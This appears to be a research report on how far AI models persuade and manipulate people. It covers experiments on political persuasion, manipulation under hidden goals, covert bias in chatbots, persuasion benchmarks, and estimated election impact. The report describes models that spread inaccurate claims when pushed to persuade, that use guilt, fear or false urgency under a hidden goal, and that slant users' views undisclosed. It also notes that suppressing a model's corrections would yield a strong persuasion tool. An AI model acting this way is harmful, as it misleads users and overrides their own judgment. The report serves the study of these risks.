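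A forecast that comes true can still do harm. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If an answer engine tells depositors that their bank is sound, they leave their money there and the bank survives. If it tells them the bank is about to fail, enough of them may withdraw to make it fail. Both forecasts would be accurate, so neither would count as a wrong answer in the expected-harm formula. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, but shows that they are often undesirable.

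In the bank example, the forecast does harm only if many depositors see it and act on it quickly, which deposit insurance gives them less reason to do. One depositor who asked privately would have almost no effect. Reach can therefore determine whether there is any harm at all, as well as how much. It can also give a company influence over events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a model fits the world better, from steering, where its predictions move the world towards outcomes that suit it. A navigation service used by most of a city's drivers could steer traffic even without permission to change road signs.

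### What the formula leaves out

The formula starts with a wrong or slanted answer, so it doesn't cover accurate but dangerous know-how. It also counts only the people who ask, though a wrong answer can harm others too, such as a child whose parent asked about a dose, or friends who have never used the system but hear a false claim from someone who has.

Some effects build up over many decisions. Shaw and Nave suggest that workers who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose their capacity for independent reasoning. Their experiments were too short to test this, but if it happens, users will become worse at catching errors, and acceptance rates measured in current experiments will underestimate how often future users accept wrong answers.

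The formula also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. If an answer engine saves nine million people five minutes each and gives one user fatal advice, the total depends on how many minutes the assessor thinks a life is worth.

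## How far can a conversation with an AI change what people believe?

A ten-minute conversation with an AI model instructed to be persuasive can shift people's political views by around ten points on a 100-point scale, and a small part of the shift can last for months. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a model. These experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is once it has started, but not how often people have such conversations in ordinary life.

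### Effects on political views

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions on political issues. They measured persuasion on a 100-point scale, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

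In UK experiments, conversations with GPT-4o shifted average agreement by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained, or roughly three to four points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two US studies. But the advantage in the UK experiments was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

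Views about presidential candidates are probably harder to change than views about single policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the model would try to persuade them, according to a press release about the research (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

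An online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that conversations with an AI shifted candidate preference by about 3 points out of 100 in the US and about 10 in Canada and Poland. About a third of the US effect remained roughly 41 days later.

The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Lin and colleagues report that in the US, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The equivalent differences in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These are differences between groups that heard opposite arguments, so the effect of one model alone is smaller. For example, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among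 people who talked to the pro-Harris model.

In the US, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model also rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote afterwards, and the ratings of Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model rose by a similar amount. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not check how anyone voted.

Effects can be larger on questions people have thought about less. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, because many Americans probably have no settled opinion on it. One conversation with a model that openly argued against a participant's position moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote among the participants on a monthly payment of $1,500, this would have been a swing of 21 percentage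 points. Eight weeks of occasional, undisclosed arguments during everyday chatbot use had about a tenth of the effect.

### AI against expert human persuaders

These numbers are easier to interpret next to what skilled people can achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in typed conversations about UK policies. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

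The AI models shifted attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters, 6.9 for professional fundraisers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person.

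The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage did disappear when the researchers limited it to the coached debaters' speed and message length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The models' advantage may therefore be specific to text. A fundraiser who usually talks to people face to face can't use tone of voice or body language in a typed chat, a disadvantage that a language model doesn't have.

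Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting change of about two points from a single conversation is still notable, but an assessor who used the immediate figure would overestimate the long-term effect almost sevenfold.

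### From views to actions

AI models can also persuade people to do things that take a little effort. In the experiments on petitions and donations described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a real name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

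In the last of their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders, who worked for a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6p, compared with 21.3p for Claude Opus 4.6. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

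Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small commitments, and nobody has shown effects of this size on larger decisions, such as whether to accept medical treatment. But small commitments are enough for some kinds of harm, since a fraudster with a large audience needs only a little money from each person.

### What makes a model more persuasive?

A company or campaign that wanted a more persuasive model could use a larger one, train it differently, give it better instructions or tell it about the person it is talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives separate estimates for each:

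| Change | Extra persuasion effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
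| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from post-training, when a developer shapes how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text. The difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

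Choosing among draft replies made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can download such models and run them on a laptop, so restricting the largest models would not stop someone with modest resources from building a persuasive chatbot, though that person would still have to find an audience.

Personalisation had a reliable but small effect, despite widespread fears about AI propaganda tailored to each voter's personality. The researchers included each participant's own explanation of their views in the model's instructions, and also trained models on people's age, politics and other details. Neither method added more than one point. Each participant had only short conversations, so the researchers could have missed a benefit that comes from knowing someone for months.

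When the researchers combined the most effective options, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. With a typical setup in their experiments, the corresponding effects were 9.4 and 15.2 points.

Studies agree less about which company's models are the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on topics such as immigration. Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than the others. In their own test of one-off conversations about basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 moved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. But the online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports no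 significant differences between the models in the election experiments.

### Why facts persuade, and what happens to accuracy

The leading explanation for these effects is that AI models make many factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares eight sets of instructions, including ones that told the model to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or focus on facts and evidence. The instructions to focus on facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Across the sets of instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasion effect.

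The comparison with expert humans fits this explanation. The unrestricted AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI models and people. Participants also rated the slowed-down AI much lower on argument strength and how much they learned, but its ratings for enjoyment and understanding fell only about half as much.

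This doesn't prove that the claims themselves change people's minds. Slowing a model down also shortens its messages, and an instruction to use evidence may alter its tone. If the number of claims does matter, each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it.

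Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly in Canada and Poland by telling some models to argue without facts or evidence. According to the online summary of their paper, this reduced the effect on candidate preference by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. The results for voting intentions are less consistent. Without facts, support for Poilievre rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.2, but they found no significant difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

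Factual arguments also seem to be better at changing views than at producing action. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the other techniques. People who already support a cause may need help deciding to act more than they need more information.

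*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study used another AI model to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. That model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5 in one study, the share fell from 70% to 56%.

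The most persuasive setups made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while an average setup made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive setups, compared with about one for an average setup.

The falsehoods may not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models make more mistakes when they try to produce as many supporting facts as possible. If so, a developer could reduce the errors without making the model much less persuasive, and accuracy rules alone wouldn't prevent AI persuasion.

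In the election experiments, accuracy did not predict how persuasive a conversation was, and the median claim scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, according to the online summary of the research. Science Media Centre Spain therefore overstates the election results when it summarises both these and the *Science* experiments as showing that inaccuracy rises with persuasive power. However, Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

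People in these conversations are bad at noticing errors. In the expert experiments, the share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the other side had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot. This weakens the argument that a read-only system is safe because its users can reject what it tells them. Users can reject a conclusion they dislike, but they often can't tell which of the 37 claims supporting it are wrong.

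### Correcting false beliefs

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which a model used evidence to argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Many researchers had doubted that facts could change such beliefs, because people often hold them as part of their identity. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and the effect lasted at least two months.

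Other researchers have since repeated the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. They also cite experiments by Boissin and colleagues in which the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the effect probably doesn't depend on people seeing machines as unusually objective.

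A chatbot's persuasiveness still depends partly on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. They told it to argue for the view that most academic economists hold and not to make up evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot with a reputation for taking sides could therefore become worse at correcting errors among the people who most distrust it.

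Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them. The effect on public knowledge therefore depends on what the model argues for, which its developer or deployer largely decides.

Warnings might help people resist persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, randomly assigned some participants to read a general warning before they talked to a model that tried to change their views. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. Labeling a message as AI-generated may not be enough, since earlier research has not found that it makes the message less persuasive. If a warning works by making people doubt everything a model tells them, it could also make them less willing to accept the model's corrections.

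### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons and evidence. They see manipulation as deliberate and think it wrongs the person even if it fails, because it does not respect their right to make up their own mind.

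The evidence about factual claims makes it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. A model that gives someone 37 true and relevant facts seems to be persuading them rationally, but it may have left out every fact on the other side, and it may produce the list faster than anyone could check it. If several of its claims are wrong, the person has been misled, though this might not count as manipulation if nobody intended it. A bad decision made as a result would be just as harmful either way.

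The speed of AI messages may also prevent people from thinking critically. Earlier research suggests that views people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if AI persuasion worked mainly by overwhelming people, its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%. This is weak evidence that people had considered the arguments, because the human effect was too small to measure well by then.

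Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation directly in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional investment funds or chose between two fictional food supplements. About a third of them read information on flip cards, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compare an AI conversation with one-sided reading material, not with no information.

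In both AI groups, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as persuading people to choose the riskier fund. In the explicit steering group, they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit group, they did not mention these techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

They measured how often the model tried to manipulate people (its propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal.

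More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found that both AI groups were more likely than the card group to change their beliefs and to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two AI groups. On finance, both AI groups were again easier to influence than the card group, but explicit steering had an extra effect only on people who already leaned towards the model's choice. On health, explicit steering made people more likely to switch supplements. Without explicit steering, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

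Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it spoke badly of other groups or encouraged participants to doubt the world around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

The differences between topics may partly reflect how the researchers designed the tasks. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so the AI was being compared with a stronger alternative. Results also differed by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, the difference was significant. A developer who tested a model only with British users on political questions would learn little about how it might influence Indian users choosing a supplement.

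Given these results, a model could pass a safety test that only counts manipulative phrases and still change many people's minds, because most of its influence may come from ordinary-looking arguments. Counting these phrases is still useful for checking whether a model treats people fairly, which matters even if the manipulation fails.

### Can automated tests measure persuasion?

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and testing whether a model can talk real people into something harmful would be unethical. So developers also use automated tests, in which another AI model often plays the listener. In MakeMePay, which OpenAI used to evaluate its o1 model, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a simulated person who has $100. Other tests ask a model to rewrite a text more persuasively or to convince a simulated listener that a false claim is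 true.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and found that the rankings mostly differed from test to test. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. For the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00, so knowing which did best on one test would not help predict which would do best on another.

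One reason is that a test score depends on both a model's ability to persuade and whether it tries. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests but last on MakeMeSay, in which a model has to trick a listener into using a secret word. It refused to play every time, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure to persuade. When they left refusals out, the average correlation rose to 0.34.

Some refusals are harder to spot. In the test with false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its replies it corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its low overall score therefore reflected how often it corrected false claims, and someone who found a way to prevent those corrections would have a very persuasive tool. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend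 that developers report refusals separately, so that readers can tell a safe model from an unpersuasive one.

Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions also ranked higher on most of the tests of honest persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with human participants, in which much of the advantage of larger models disappeared once researchers accounted for basic skills such as staying on topic. A high score may therefore reflect a model's general ability to complete tasks rather than a particular skill at changing minds.

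Even if a test ranks models perfectly, a simulated listener accepting a false claim 91% of the time doesn't mean that 91% of people would. The listener in these tests was usually a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, which has no money to lose and no friends to ask for advice. In a test about eating less meat, the researchers gave it two personalities, one easy to persuade and one difficult. Models that did better with one tended to do slightly worse with the other (a correlation of −0.30), so the ranking depended on which personality the listener had.

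The listener can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than it had with real participants. They think this was because simulated people respond differently from real ones. A developer who relied on simulations alone could therefore misjudge how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as well as how often those techniques work.

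## Do these effects carry over from experiments to ordinary life?

AI persuasion is probably much weaker in ordinary life than in experiments, but nobody has a good measure of how much weaker. In an experiment, a person spends ten minutes discussing a political topic with a model that argues for one side, which most people rarely do in ordinary life. However, a chatbot may also influence people who only wanted help with something else, and most persuasion experiments don't test this.

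### Why the effects may shrink

Researchers paid the participants in the persuasion experiments, and those in the US election experiment also knew that the model would try to change their minds. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, a press release about the large UK experiments, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) accept that the real-world effect may depend on people's willingness to hold long, effortful conversations about politics.

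Getting people to take part is probably the bigger of the two problems. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to hide their persuasive intent, and the models still got many more people to sign. But those people had already agreed to join a study and talk to a chatbot.

People's own political conversations with AI look quite different from those in experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, found that information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Its broad definition of politics included taxes and state services, but use remained mostly practical even without the most administrative conversations.

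Outside experiments, many people never ask chatbots about politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. Undecided voters, whom campaigns would most like to reach, may be the hardest to reach through chatbots. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 9% of them said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans.

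Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest sceptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that a message rarely overcomes voters' party loyalties, social ties and material interests, and that voters have so little attention to spare that one more message adds little. They also find little evidence that people change their politics to match a long-term partner, and ask why a chatbot would do better. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change.

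Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. If both parties run equally persuasive chatbots and reach equally many voters, some people will change their minds in each direction and the result will stay the same. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that voters can ignore any of them.

### Advertising as a baseline

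Political advertising shows how little a well-funded attempt at mass persuasion can achieve. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Other researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

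Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They contrast this with the shift of two to three points on a 100-point scale in the US chatbot experiment, and conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". But the advertising figure comes from real campaigns and the chatbot figure from an online experiment, so the difference in setting may explain some of the gap.

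Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made a fairer comparison by testing a chatbot and a video in the same experiment. They asked 5,198 people whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants discussed this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

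So a video can also have a double-digit effect when researchers make people watch it. Views on a single policy are easier to change than votes, which explains part of the difference from field results, but forced attention probably explains much of it. Newer models might be more persuasive than the videos, since later experiments found that AI could out-argue expert debaters, but they could still persuade only the people who talked to them.

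### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter with each method. For adverts, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube advert they couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure, which reduces the five-week effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand viewings, each viewing costs 5 cents, so persuading one voter would cost $100 ($0.05 / 0.0005).

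For the chatbot, they tried out three ways of finding people to talk to it, and assumed that each conversation would have the full five-point effect:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants | $2.39 | $48 |

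The chatbot looks cheaper only because the discounts are unequal. If adverts keep 14% of their experimental effect, as the median expert estimated, their cost per persuaded voter falls to about $7. If chatbots also keep 14%, their cost rises to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found signs in the transcripts that participants from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

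Finding enough people to talk to a chatbot would also be difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with no discount, 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but that the risk would probably grow as more people used them.

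These costs apply to a campaign that has to find its own audience. The owner of a popular answer engine already has one, and its users choose the topic and read the reply attentively because they asked for it. The cost estimates are therefore a good reason to doubt that an outside campaign could cheaply persuade millions of voters, but they are little help in predicting what happens if a widely used service has a political slant.

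### AI in recent elections

Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and found that AI had much less influence than many people had predicted. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 vote, a fake recording spread of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. The pro-Russian side won, though distrust of institutions and existing support for Russia could explain the result without the recording.

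Most of this evidence is about fakes that people share in public. A slanted answer in a private chat would not appear in any count of viral posts, so the low counts are only weak evidence about read-only systems.

Simon and Altay discuss chatbots separately, arguing that a wrong answer from a chatbot is much like a wrong remark from a friend, which people usually handle without changing their politics. Companies can also stop their systems from answering election questions, as Google has done for some topics. But Simon and Altay accept that a chatbot could do more harm if it replaces better sources. They also can't rule out that a company would slant its own system, although they expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts.

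Chatbot use for political information has grown since then. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% found them accurate and 40% felt some influence on their voting intentions. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC before the 2026 US midterms, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026).

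Some of these people wanted more than facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised voting for Karen Bass over Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. McQue (2026) also reports that chatbots recommended candidates, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

People may rely on chatbots more than they say they trust them. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 66% of US adults said that verification by an AI bot or agent would be unlikely to make them consider information factual. Luettgau and colleagues see a similar gap in the UK, where trust in AI is low but its use for information is widespread. They also note that very few studies outside the laboratory connect chatbot use to later attitudes or behaviour. Surveys of use therefore can't show whether chatbots changed any votes.

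### Does ordinary use leave people better informed?

In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, chatbot users learned about as much as people using internet search, which suggests that these effects carry over to ordinary life, at least with mainstream models. After researching topics such as climate change and immigration, both groups agreed more with true statements and less with false ones. The chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

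In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to people's political views, compared with the ordinary model. This supports the sceptics, because similar instructions had large effects in the persuasion experiments. The instructions may have had less effect here because people researching a question decide what to ask, which gives the model less opportunity to build a case.

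The researchers did not test models known for a strong political bias, and they say their results might underestimate the effects of such models. They also studied short sessions during a single election cycle, with models that mostly could not search the web.

### Influence without an argument

Biased models can change people's choices even when people think they are just getting help. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo hidden instructions to take a liberal or conservative view, or left it neutral, and did not tell participants that it might be biased.

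In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. They treated it much like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats became more favourable with the conservative model than with the neutral one, and Republicans became less favourable with the liberal model.

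In the other task, participants divided a city's remaining budget among four services, got feedback from the model and then revised their plans. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

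About 54% of participants with a biased model noticed the bias, but noticing did not measurably reduce its effect. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing gave some protection. Fisher and colleagues also found that the biased and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things, such as safety or fairness. This makes it less certain that people would notice if a company slanted its system.

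Fisher and colleagues created the slant themselves and measured only its immediate effect. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied slants that models already had. In simulated votes between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 16 of 18 models chose Biden every time. The researchers then ran an experiment with 935 registered US voters, most of whom discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after five exchanges. Nearly a quarter of initially neutral participants moved towards him.

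Potter and colleagues could not establish which feature of the conversations caused this, and current models may lean differently. Their result still matters for the argument about opposing campaigns, because if most popular models lean the same way, the models' effects add up rather than cancel out.

Writing aids can influence people's opinions by influencing what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in the post and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the ideas it suggests, so a suggestion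 can determine what they think about before they have formed a view.

These experiments answer the objection that people seldom seek out political arguments, but they don't show that the influence lasts. The best evidence on whether it lasts is less worrying, because the undisclosed arguments in Velez and colleagues' eight-week study had little effect.

### From conversations to votes

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the step from experiments to ordinary life. Suppose a state has five million voters and a popular AI model favours one candidate:

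Votes gained = V × s × p × r

In an election with 5,000,000 voters, AP-NORC's poll suggests that about a fifth would discuss the election with the model. In the US election experiment, Kamala Harris gained 2.1 percentage points in vote choice, and about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after some six weeks. If the effect on vote choice is the same outside the laboratory and a third of it remains on election day, the candidate gains 5,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.021 × 1/3 = 7,000 votes. If all of these voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent, the margin changes by 14,000.

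Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about five million, so an effect of this size could decide a very close state. But that estimate holds only if a million ordinary conversations are all as persuasive as those in the experiment and all favour the same candidate. If 60% favoured one candidate and 40% the other, the net gain would fall from 7,000 votes to 1,400.

The experts' estimates for YouTube adverts give some idea of how much an effect might shrink outside the laboratory. Applied to the original 7,000 votes, they give:

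| Share of the laboratory effect that remains in ordinary life | Votes gained | Largest change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 60% (highest estimate) | 4,200 | 8,400 |
| 14% (median estimate) | 980 | 1,960 |
| 1% (lowest estimate) | 70 | 140 |

This discount matters most because it is the least certain. The highest and lowest expert estimates differ by a factor of 60, and they are 12 people's guesses about video adverts. Other assumptions change the result less. Using the 9% of undecided voters who expected to use a chatbot, instead of a fifth of all voters, would roughly halve it. Ignoring decay, which would be reasonable for conversations on the day before the vote, would triple it. A chatbot could keep more of its effect outside experiments than an advert does because users choose to consult it, or less because most of them only want a fact or help with a form.

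## How many people do answer engines reach, and how often are they wrong?

Google's AI summaries reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, and more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. In audits published in 2026, error rates ranged from about 9% for Google's summaries on hard trivia questions to about a third for Claude on questions about how to vote. But multiplying these rates by user counts doesn't show how many people answer engines mislead, because the test questions differ from what people usually ask, and many readers never rely on the answer.

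### What the user numbers count

Google and OpenAI measure their audiences in different ways:

| Service | What a user does | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results | Searches as usual | Over 2.5 billion (May 2026) | Month |
| AI Mode, a chatbot-like part of Google Search | Chooses AI Mode | Over 1 billion (May 2026) | Month |
| Gemini, Google's chatbot app | Opens the app | Over 1 billion (October 2026) | Month |
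| ChatGPT | Opens ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Week |

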